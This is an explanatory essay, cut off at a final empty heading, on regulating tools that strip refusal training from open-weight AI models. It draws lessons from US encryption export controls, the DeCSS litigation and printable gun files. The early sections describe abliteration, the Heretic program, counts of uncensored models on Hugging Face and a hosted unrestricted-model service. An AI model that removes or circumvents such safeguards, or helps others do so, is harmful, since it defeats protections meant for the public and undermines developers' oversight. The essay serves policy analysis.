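# What encryption export controls and printable firearm files teach about regulating safeguard-removal tools

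## What is a safeguard-removal tool, and why compare it with encryption, DeCSS and gun files?

A safeguard-removal tool is software or a service that alters an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it no longer refuses requests. Most large developers train their models to turn down questions about, for example, making explosives at home, and a removal tool undoes that training. This used to take time and expertise, but by 2026 amateurs could do it. Members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of altered models in late April, and lawmakers are now asking whether the law can control the tools that make them.

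Encryption software in the 1990s, the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS in 1999 and files for 3D-printing guns from 2013 onwards all made widely available something that a government or an industry had relied on keeping scarce. Each time, somebody tried to stop the code from spreading, and the attempts produced statutes, court judgments and some evidence of what people did next. Safeguard-removal tools have no such record yet, which is the main reason to compare them with these older cases.

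### Weights and refusals

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 2026, likens the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Some models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are closed, which means users can send questions and get answers but can't access the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI has published some of these models, as have the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

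The developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*. An open-weight model runs on other people's machines, sometimes without an internet connection, and nobody can recall it.

AI models are trained to refuse requests that their developers consider harmful. A model that has learned enough chemistry to help a student has also learned some that would help a poisoner, and refusal training mostly changes which answers it gives, rather than what it has learned. The refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else, so a person who holds the weights can alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, concludes that both open-weight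 and closed models can have safeguards, but that those of open-weight models are much easier to remove. The report adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them, and it focuses on highly motivated malicious actors.

Removal also differs from "jailbreaking", which uses clever wording to get a model past its refusals. A jailbreak has to work again in each conversation, and the developer of a closed model can train against it. Removal permanently changes the model, and people can then share the changed file. One family of removal methods is commonly called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

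### The supply of altered models

The best available measure of supply is the number of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Michigan Public, it had about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 for July. The May and July figures do not show a trend, because the July count includes any model tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", while the May count includes only abliterated models.

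Wider definitions had already produced larger totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on the site. The number of newly created ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The most downloaded, with about 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is the French company Mistral's original release rather than a copy with its refusals removed. A count of models that do not refuse therefore includes original releases as well as altered copies, and a law using that definition would cover some ordinary products.

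*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. Its researchers searched Hugging Face by keyword in English, Chinese and Japanese, crawled the pages of 15 prolific producers, and used a language model to sort the 17,727 candidates. They identified 12,360 repositories (project pages) with some connection to guardrail removal. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies, and the rest held merged models and harmful training datasets. Because about two-thirds of the apparent supply is repackaging, the total is a poor measure of how many different altered models exist, but it suggests how many copies might remain if an original were deleted. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

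Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, accounts for some of the recent growth in interest. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Heretic is openly available on GitHub under its developer's own name, although Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee, speaking about the House demonstration, described such software as being on "kind of the black market".

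That developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, calls refusal training "censorship" and regards a model as a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine, which criminals will use as they use other tools. He objects that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing order will become permanent. He also maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports this claim without figures. Figures would be hard to collect, because the models run on their users' own computers and nobody sees the questions.

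Abliteration.ai, which started in Palo Alto in 2025, rents out access to open-weight models it has altered. Customers use them through a web browser or a programming interface, so they need neither the skill to change a model nor the hardware to run one. At the end of August 2026 the company launched a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. It told Gizmodo that its models will still not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company launched a cheaper version of a DeepSeek model on 23 October.

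The company says its purpose is defence. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, wants security teams to "move as fast as possible" by imitating what attackers would do, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as teams that test systems by attacking them, content moderators, machine-learning researchers, and defence and government contractors. The company also offers a filter that lets customers set their own rules for when the system allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates a request. But the service had no robust identity checks when SC Media described it, and without them the company cannot know whether its customers are defenders.

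The firm also promises on its website that the modified model keeps the original's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, but *Guardrails Under Test* notes that removing safeguards can measurably degrade a model's performance. The loss probably varies from model to model.

### Four things a rule might target

"Removal tools" is a loose phrase, and a law against them could land on any of four objects with very different owners and uses.

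A research paper is the furthest from any harm. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and his colleagues reported that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Heretic and similar programs draw on that line of work, but anyone trying to make refusals harder to remove can use it too. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the results, and he has called for research into ways to let users customise models without removing every safeguard. A rule against such a paper would restrict scientific publishing.

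A removal program such as Heretic turns a finding into software that a person can run. It contains no weapon recipe and no model, and it does nothing until someone supplies a model. Programmers can read its source code, learn from it and argue about it, and a computer can also run it. Lawyers use the term "functional code" when they consider what code makes a machine do rather than what it tells a reader. Much of the litigation over the older technologies was about whether the code's function or its meaning to readers mattered more.

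An already modified model is a file of weights that people can use without running or understanding a removal program. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but he sees a gap between that and distributing the results on a mass scale. Such files are hard to define in a rule because refusal is a matter of degree. One altered version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, according to its maker, and Abliteration.ai's models keep two prohibitions. A statute would have to say how much refusal is enough. Labels only sometimes help identify these files. In early October Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, while others by the same maker with vaguer names stayed up.

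A hosted service is a control point, meaning an identifiable actor through which the authorities can enforce a rule. It is a business with an address, a payment system and customers, and it can switch a model off. A paper or a file that thousands of people have already copied offers no similar control point, although the websites that distribute it may. How well the authorities can control a hosted service depends on where it operates. *Guardrails Under Test* warns of a frontier system stripped of its safeguards and run as a service from a permissive country, open to anyone with an account.

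### The three earlier disputes

For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to send it abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The control it defeated was the ability of police and intelligence agencies to read what they intercept. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP, released in 1991, was soon in use overseas despite the licence rule.

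DeCSS, a program by the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and anonymous collaborators, appeared on the internet in 1999. It defeated the scrambling system that kept films on DVD from playing on equipment the film industry had not approved. Hollywood studios sued under a new American law against circumvention tools, which are devices, programs or services for getting past a technical lock on a copyrighted work.

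In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Such files let people bypass gun licensing, used here broadly to mean the dealers, background checks and serial numbers that a state uses to find out who has a firearm. The State Department told the group to take the files down, citing arms export rules.

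None of the three matches removal tools exactly. Encryption adds a protection rather than removing one. DeCSS is the closest match in mechanism because, like a removal tool, it undoes a restriction that the product's maker built in. But the worst outcome in the DVD case was lost revenue, so the gun files are a closer match in the severity of potential harm.

### The legal terms

An export control is a rule requiring a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. Under American rules, even a conversation inside the country can count as an export if the listener is a foreigner. Export rules generally do not cover information already made public, which is called the publication exclusion. Encryption and gun files both tested the limits of this exclusion, because posting a file on an open website both publishes it and sends it to every country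 with an internet connection.

A licence requirement for putting code online can also be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government cited national security.

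Most rules on technology do not single out a message, so courts judge them under a less demanding test called intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rules that do single out a message face strict scrutiny and seldom survive it. Much can therefore depend on how a judge first describes the code. A ban on a removal program would likely face intermediate scrutiny if it targets what the program does to a model, and the government would have a fair chance of winning. If the ban targets what the code teaches, the government will probably lose.

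All of these technologies pose the problem of dual use. In export law, the term covers items with both civilian and military applications; more broadly, it means having both legitimate and harmful uses. PGP protected both dissidents and criminals, and DeCSS let people watch discs they had bought but also copy discs they had not. Schwartz, whose company tracks the abuse of altered models, says these models also help with catching bad actors and with cybersecurity research, and the police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Legislators have often responded with a purpose test, which bans a tool based on what it was designed, marketed or intended for. Under such a test, Heretic and a model with "offensive cyber" in its name could be treated quite differently, even if they have much the same effect on refusals.

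## Why did the United States restrict encryption exports, and why did it relax the rules?

The United States restricted encryption exports mainly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. It relaxed the rules between 1996 and 2000, after the internet had made encryption necessary for ordinary businesses and free software had made it hard to contain. Even critics accept that the controls held back strong encryption for years. The controls also left weak ciphers in a large share of the world's web servers, where researchers found them in 2015, long after the rules behind them had lapsed.

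### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s nearly all buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments, and American law treated it as military equipment. The US Munitions List covered it regardless of its strength or purpose, and the State Department decided who could export it. The Commerce Department controlled dual-use goods under a separate list. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested, compares the two systems. Commerce had 120 days to decide, had to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent, and could have its decisions reviewed in court. State had no deadline, could refuse a licence on very general grounds, and faced no court review.

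Until 1994, almost every encryption export needed its own licence unless the seller went through an approved foreign distributor. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* why this suited commerce badly. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business allows for buying even a major system. The application also had to name the final customer, whom a manufacturer selling through resellers might not know. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the applications, and the reasons for a refusal were sometimes secret.

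The council's study committee, which questioned senior officials, concluded that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials did not expect to prevent it, and they accepted that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run. The second was to let the government see, and have some influence over, what companies were developing, since companies had to show the authorities a product before exporting it.

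That influence extended to products sold at home, although no law restricted encryption inside the United States. In the 1970s the NSA had hoped for legal control over cryptographic research, like the control the government claimed over atomic energy, but it got only a recommendation that researchers voluntarily send it their papers. Export rules proved more effective. The typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad and didn't want to build, market and support two versions of each product, so it often sold the weaker exportable version to everybody.

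Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, sold a boxed version with strong encryption in American shops. Its free download, which most Americans used, had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with weak encryption as the default. The State Department and the NSA even claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but let users add their own, although the regulations did not mention such programs.

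Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules, and their account is openly critical. But even the FBI, which was on the other side of the debate, told the council's committee that the rules had quite possibly slowed the spread of encryption in the American market and reduced sales there.

### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on a faster export route for mass-market programs. These programs could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if they used one of two approved ciphers from RSA Data Security, with keys no longer than 40 bits.

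An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other flaw, an attacker has to try keys one after another until a readable message appears. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for one using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key at that rate would take about 15 days. The student needed eight, close to the average, since a search typically succeeds about halfway through.

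| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

The 56-bit row shows the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. Searching all the 56-bit keys takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as searching all the 40-bit keys. A million of the student's computers could do it in about a day, so a rich government might have been able to break DES, particularly with purpose-built machines. The same million computers would need nearly a billion times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

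The council's committee could not find an analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise. By the time it reported, 40-bit encryption had already been publicly broken. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to decrypt a test order sent through Netscape's "secure" form. He noted that many people had access to that much computing power.

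Even so, allowing 40-bit keys was not an easy concession for the NSA. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording. When few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out as interesting. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agency could have broken any single message but could not have sorted the traffic in time.

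The rules were looser for some users and products. Banks could buy encryption products of any strength for moving money, and the State Department generally licensed stronger encryption for the foreign offices of American companies. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering also went onto the lenient list. These exemptions did not always help, because companies did not know about them or did not trust them. Kerberos, a program for controlling access to computer systems, had a small amount of code for keeping messages secret, but most sites that distributed it removed all its cryptographic code to avoid the export rules.

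### PGP

The licensing system was built for software from companies with something to lose. But Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous standing in cryptography, gave away his program, PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). It combined several well-known methods to encrypt email and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. After copies turned up abroad, a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him for more than a year.

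The law was unclear on what counted as exporting software. Mailing a disk to another country clearly did. But if somebody in the United States put a program on an American server and a foreigner downloaded it, the council's committee could find no official document that settled whether the upload or the download was the export. The closest was a March 1994 letter from the State Department to a lawyer, which appeared to accept that a person could post encryption software on a server that admitted only American and Canadian users. Another acceptable method was to keep the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, next to a notice that gave the current name and said the software was for users in those two countries.

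While the case was open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, printed in a font designed for scanners so that readers could easily turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not challenge the book. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging Zimmermann and did not explain why.

Diffie and Landau suggest that the book explains the decision, which is plausible but still a guess. The case produced no ruling that anyone else could rely on, and it left the government in an awkward position. The government never claimed that it could license printed source code, but it still maintained that the same code in electronic form needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged that distinction in court.

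### The Clipper chip and key recovery

The Clinton administration also tried letting people have strong encryption as long as the government kept a key. In early 1993 it proposed replacing DES with an 80-bit cipher in a device called the Clipper chip. An 80-bit cipher has about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES, which uses 56 bits, so the new standard would have protected its users much better against everyone except the government. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the makers would split each chip's key and deposit the parts with federal agencies, and officials with legal authority could put them back together.

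The government adopted the standard in February 1994, but hardly anyone bought products that used it. In August 1995 the administration tried to encourage escrow by offering to ease the export of software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were "properly escrowed". By 1996 "key escrow" had such a bad reputation that officials spoke of "key recovery" instead, meaning that someone other than the user could retrieve the key when the authorities lawfully demanded it.

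A National Research Council committee reported in the middle of this campaign. It concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that encryption's spread outside government was inevitable in the long run. Opponents of the government's policy had expected the committee to endorse it. Many of the committee's sixteen members were former officials, and thirteen held security clearances. Those thirteen also judged that the public could debate the matter properly without the secret evidence.

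In proposals that circulated on a mailing list as the *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996), the committee recommended relaxing the controls step by step rather than abolishing them. It said products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and stronger ones should go quickly to approved foreign companies that were willing to hand over decrypted information when the law required it.

### From licences to notification

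The administration then partly relaxed the rules. On 30 December 1996, the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all encryption from the munitions list except items designed or adapted for military use. For two years, the Commerce Department's companion rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), let companies export 56-bit products if they made "satisfactory commitments" to build or market key-recovery products. Companies could export key-recovery products of any key length after a single review.

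The change was smaller than it looked, since the officials who had handled encryption at State moved to Commerce along with the work. The Justice Department also joined the process, and the government increasingly defended the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Diffie and Landau think this argument backfired. Policies designed for the police, who need a particular suspect's messages under a court order, did little for intelligence agencies that wanted to monitor foreign traffic broadly and in secret, so those agencies became less enthusiastic about the proposals.

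The key recovery policy did not last its planned two years. In September 1998 the government eased the export of 56-bit products generally, but by then customers expected 128-bit keys. Longer keys required almost no extra computation, so buyers saw no reason to accept shorter ones.

The administration had more success abroad at first. Later in 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. The administration hoped that the other members would restrict anything stronger. Then details emerged of ECHELON, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected was used for commercial spying. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now had a shared reason to want it, and in June 2000 the European Union announced the end of controls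 on encryption trade among its members and with close partners.

Meanwhile, Congress was threatening to relax the rules itself. The Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill cleared five House committees in 1999. On 16 September, before the bill reached a vote in the full House, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes. This kept control of the rules with the executive and pleased Silicon Valley, whose support Gore wanted for his presidential campaign.

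The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Its stated aims were to support law enforcement and national security, protect privacy and promote electronic commerce (Federal Register, 2000). Key length stopped being a major factor. Companies could sell "retail" products, roughly those sold widely and without customisation, almost anywhere after a one-time review, and could ship if they heard nothing within thirty days. Anyone could post freely available source code after telling the Commerce Department where it was. The drafters made this last change partly to take account of "open source" development (Federal Register, 2000).

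In October, after the European announcement, another Federal Register rule (2000) dropped the thirty-day wait for exports to the EU and certain other countries and ended the distinction between government and private buyers there. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that now runs the system, let exporters ship mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most destinations without a licence after a thirty-day review.

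Diffie and Landau give the internet the most weight in explaining why the rules were relaxed, because it created demand for encryption and made information harder to contain. They also stress open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. The controls depended on a manufacturer who could be held responsible for a finished product, but a loose group of programmers in several countries had no such manufacturer. If an American open-source operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, which would not be secure enough for them while the export rules discouraged strong encryption.

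These pressures had been building for years, so they explain the direction of the policy better than its timing. The SAFE bill is the most likely reason the change came in September 1999. The security agencies still kept some control over exports. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government could still review products before sale, receive reports afterwards, and license strong encryption for foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. The January 2000 rule also kept products for protecting large communications networks out of the retail category, which mattered to the agencies because national networks were the main targets of American interception.

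### Did the controls delay strong encryption?

Supporters of the controls pointed out that the agencies could still read a significant share of the traffic intercepted around the world in the mid-1990s, because it was unencrypted. Commercial use of encryption was not yet widespread abroad. American products dominated the market, so restricting their export was bound to affect what foreigners used.

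The council's committee largely agreed, and said the controls had made "a nontrivial impact". More than half of world sales in information technology came from the United States, and a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no foreign-made general-purpose software with built-in encryption. This mattered because most people and companies use what is already in the software they buy. Separate encryption programs existed, many of them free on the internet, but they were less convenient and had no established company behind them.

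However, the committee could not say how much of the delay was due to the rules. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where anyone could legally buy it, and the committee attributed this to some mixture of export controls and indifference to security. The controls also did not reach the most important targets, because major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which were unbreakable in practice.

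Opponents of the controls cited the number of encryption products made abroad. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than ordinary DES. The researchers also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in at least 67 countries. They judged the average quality of the foreign products comparable with that of American ones.

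Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of this survey. The count is still useful, but it covers only which products were available, not how many people used them. A list can also make products seem better than they are. The council's committee had examined product brochures from an earlier stage of the same survey and found serious weaknesses. The compilers had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. One British product accepted a single-character key. The committee added that American products were not necessarily better.

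The German company Brokat is better evidence that the controls helped foreign competitors. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by a presidential advisory committee that credited Brokat with half of the European market, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The controls had also cost American companies sales of other software. The committee found that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door, and it blamed this partly on the US government's insistence on key recovery.

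Both sides were therefore right about different users. The rules delayed default encryption, because a few large American companies supplied most of it and those companies obeyed. Diffie and Landau, critics of the policy, write that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. But the rules did little to stop people who were prepared to look for encryption themselves. Anyone who hopes to control safeguard-removal tools faces the same division between businesses that need to sell a product and individuals who only need to find a file.

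### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The delay caused a problem that nobody had accounted for at the time. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s, the designers of this process had to serve both American users, who could have strong encryption, and foreign users, who could not, so they included weak "export-grade" ciphers among the choices.

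Besides limiting ordinary ciphers to 40-bit keys, the rules generally set a 512-bit limit on the numbers used in the public-key method by which a browser and server agree on a secret key. Public-key methods need much longer numbers than ordinary ciphers because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of trying every key. By 2015, a 512-bit number was easy to attack.

By then modern browsers did not request export-grade connections. The FREAK attack, which researchers announced on 3 March 2015, got around this. An attacker positioned between the browser and the server changed the browser's opening message so that it requested the export option. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then factor the key, using several hours of rented computing that cost about $100, and read or alter the traffic. Many servers kept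 using the same weak key until they were restarted, so factoring it once could expose many connections.

Researchers at the University of Michigan (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust still offered the option. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Attack of the week* (2015), gives the number scanned as 14 million, which means about 5 million were exposed. Most appeared to belong to content distribution networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver other firms' web pages. The share fell to 6.5% within a week, probably because a few such companies could fix a great many servers. The US Senate and Securities and Exchange Commission sites were among those still exposed on 10 March.

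A second attack, Logjam, exploited the export-grade version of another key-exchange method. For *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned the million most popular web domains. Of the 539,000 that supported secure connections, 8.4%, or about 45,000, accepted the weak option. The flaw was in the protocol's design. The server's signed message did not show whether it belonged to a strong or a weak exchange, so a browser could prevent the attack only by refusing short prime numbers. Breaking the exchange took a week of preparation for each prime and then about a minute for each connection, and two primes covered 92% of the vulnerable sites.

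These percentages measure how many servers an attacker could have exploited. They do not show whether anyone did, and FREAK also needed a browser with the bug. Fixing the problem took longer than the first week suggested. Adrian (2016) reports in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that 1.8% of trusted servers still offered FREAK's weak keys a year later. He also describes a third attack, DROWN, which used export ciphers in an even older protocol and threatened 33% of all secure web servers in March 2016.

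Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers wrote the protocol. That seems right about the origin of the weakness, but the industry let it survive. Nothing had required the weak options since 2000, but programmers kept them so that old software would still connect. The more common of the two Logjam primes first appeared in Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005. The lesson for AI is narrower than critics of encryption controls sometimes suggest, because this damage came from a rule that rewarded companies for shipping a weakened product, and a ban on removal tools would not create that incentive.

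### What survives today

Encryption is still a controlled export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, last updated in February 2025, requires a licence to export listed encryption products, software and technology anywhere except Canada. Most can be exported without one under a standing permission called License Exception ENC, sometimes after a review or a report. This section no longer applies to mass-market products once the maker or the bureau has classified them. The remaining exports are reviewed case by case, with the closest attention given to sales to sensitive foreign government customers.

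The regulation still in force contains the justification that President Clinton gave in 1996, which rests on the idea of functional code. It controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any informational or theoretical value the software may have.

The rules are much lighter for published source code. The publication exclusion generally covers it, even if the author charges a fee for commercial products based on it. Publishers must notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. They must email the Bureau of Industry and Security and a second government address with either the code's web address or a copy, but they do not have to wait for an answer. They must notify both again if the code moves, but not if it changes while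 staying at the same address.

The bureau's guidance page, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations), describes the email as a condition for published source code in general and omits the limit to non-standard methods. The regulation is the binding text, so someone who publishes code using only standard ciphers does not have to send notice. A compiled program is also not subject to the rules if its source code is public and the author has sent any required notice. However, a company that builds published code into its own product has made a new item and must check that product against the rules separately.

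## Did the ban on DeCSS stop people from copying DVDs?

The ban did not stop people from copying DVDs, because free copies of DeCSS had spread around the world before any court acted, but it kept established companies from selling DVD copiers to the general public. Most of these cases relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which is still the main American law on tools that get past digital locks.

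### The lock on the disc

Film studios wanted to sell digital films but worried that a digital copy, unlike a copied videotape, is as good as the original. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), and DVDs went on sale early the next year. CSS encrypts the film, and decrypting it requires several keys, some stored on the disc and some in the player. Manufacturers could get keys only by signing a licence that forbade them to build machines that copied films, so the owner of a disc could play the film but not save it.

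CSS mainly hindered ordinary DVD owners. Commercial pirates with the right equipment could copy a disc with its encryption intact, as Norway's Borgarting Appellate Court noted in *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003).

CSS was also weak, partly because American export rules limited its keys to 40 bits. In late 1999, the programmer Frank Stevenson found that a fault in the design reduced the real protection to about 16 bits, or about 65,536 possible keys. His program could decrypt a disc in less than a second.

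DeCSS decrypted a film as a licensed player would, then saved it as an ordinary computer file. An anonymous programmer called "the nomad" worked out the method by taking apart Xing's licensed software player, which barely protected its keys. Jon Lech Johansen, then 15, added a user interface that let people with no technical knowledge run the program, and he posted the program on 6 October 1999.

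Johansen wanted to keep the source code secret, because the licensing body could withdraw Xing's keys and DeCSS would then stop working. The secret lasted less than three weeks, until somebody posted the code anonymously on 25 October. But by then the programmers had other keys, and Stevenson's program soon made keys unnecessary, so withdrawing Xing's keys would no longer have solved the problem.

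### What section 1201 prohibits

Congress passed the DMCA in October 1998. Section 1201, reproduced in *Chapter 12* of the U.S. Copyright Office's edition of the copyright law, prohibits two things. The first is circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to decrypt the work, or to bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.

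The second is trafficking, which includes making a circumvention tool, importing it, offering it to the public or providing it to anyone. A supplier is liable on any one of three grounds:

- The tool is "primarily designed or produced" for circumvention.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
- The supplier, or a partner acting with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for circumvention.

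Any one of these grounds is enough to make a tool illegal, so a tool built to break a lock is banned however it is advertised, and a general-purpose tool can become illegal if it is advertised for breaking locks. A parallel provision bans trafficking in tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as copy controls, but Section 1201 does not ban the act of defeating those measures.

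Congress delayed section 1201's ban on circumvention by two years, but the ban on circumvention tools took effect at once. So when the film studios sued over DeCSS in January 2000, an American who decrypted a disc was not yet violating section 1201, but anyone who supplied the program was.

The law is still more lenient toward users than suppliers. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants three-year exemptions to users whom the ban on circumvention would otherwise keep from making lawful use of particular kinds of work. AI researchers were among those who asked for an exemption in 2024. But under section 1201(a)(1)(E) an exemption is no defence to a trafficking claim. The Librarian can allow a film teacher to decrypt a disc but cannot allow anyone to give the teacher a program that does it, so teachers who cannot write their own have to find one that was supplied illegally.

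The penalties also depend on the supplier's motive. A copyright owner can sue any supplier for $200 to $2,500 per device or offer, but prosecutors can charge only those who broke the law wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Someone who gives a tool away for no gain can therefore be sued but not prosecuted under this law.

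### The injunction against 2600

Eric Corley's magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* put DeCSS on its website in November 1999. Eight studios sued, and on 20 January 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the magazine to take the program down. It complied, but kept a list of links to other sites that offered DeCSS and urged readers around the world to post more copies. Corley called this "electronic civil disobedience". By July the list had nearly 500 links.

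Kaplan ruled for the studios that August in *Universal City Studios, Inc., et al. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes, et al* (2000), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. He thought the question of primary design was easy, because Johansen and Corley had both admitted that decrypting CSS was all the program did. Corley's lawyers replied that the programmers had wanted a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player in 1999. Kaplan doubted this, since DeCSS ran only on Windows, but he also held that their motive made no difference because the law concerned what the tool was for.

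Section 1201 has an exception for reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. It covers people who need to make one program work with another and lets them share what they learn only for that purpose. Corley had not done any reverse engineering and had offered DeCSS to everybody, so the exception did not apply.

The defence also argued that CSS, a 40-bit cipher, was too weak to count as a measure that "effectively controls access", which is what the statute protects. Kaplan rejected this argument because it would mean that the law protected only measures nobody could break.

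Kaplan was more cautious about restricting links, because website owners who feared being sued might remove harmless ones. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked site, knew that it was illegal to offer it, and kept the link to spread the program. Corley met all three conditions. Kaplan expected the order to matter most for foreign websites, which the studios might not be able to sue in the United States. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld both parts of the injunction in *Universal v. Corley*, a decision better known for its holding on code and free speech.

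The studios conceded that they had no direct proof of anyone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet, but their expert showed that it was possible. He decrypted *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes and spent another 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the compressed picture. He then traded the result for a copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger from a chat room, and the trade took six hours. Kaplan compared DeCSS to a bank vault's combination printed in a newspaper, because the bank would have to change the lock even if nobody had used the combination. The comparison supports an injunction, but it isn't evidence of how many people were copying films.

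### When the code is already everywhere

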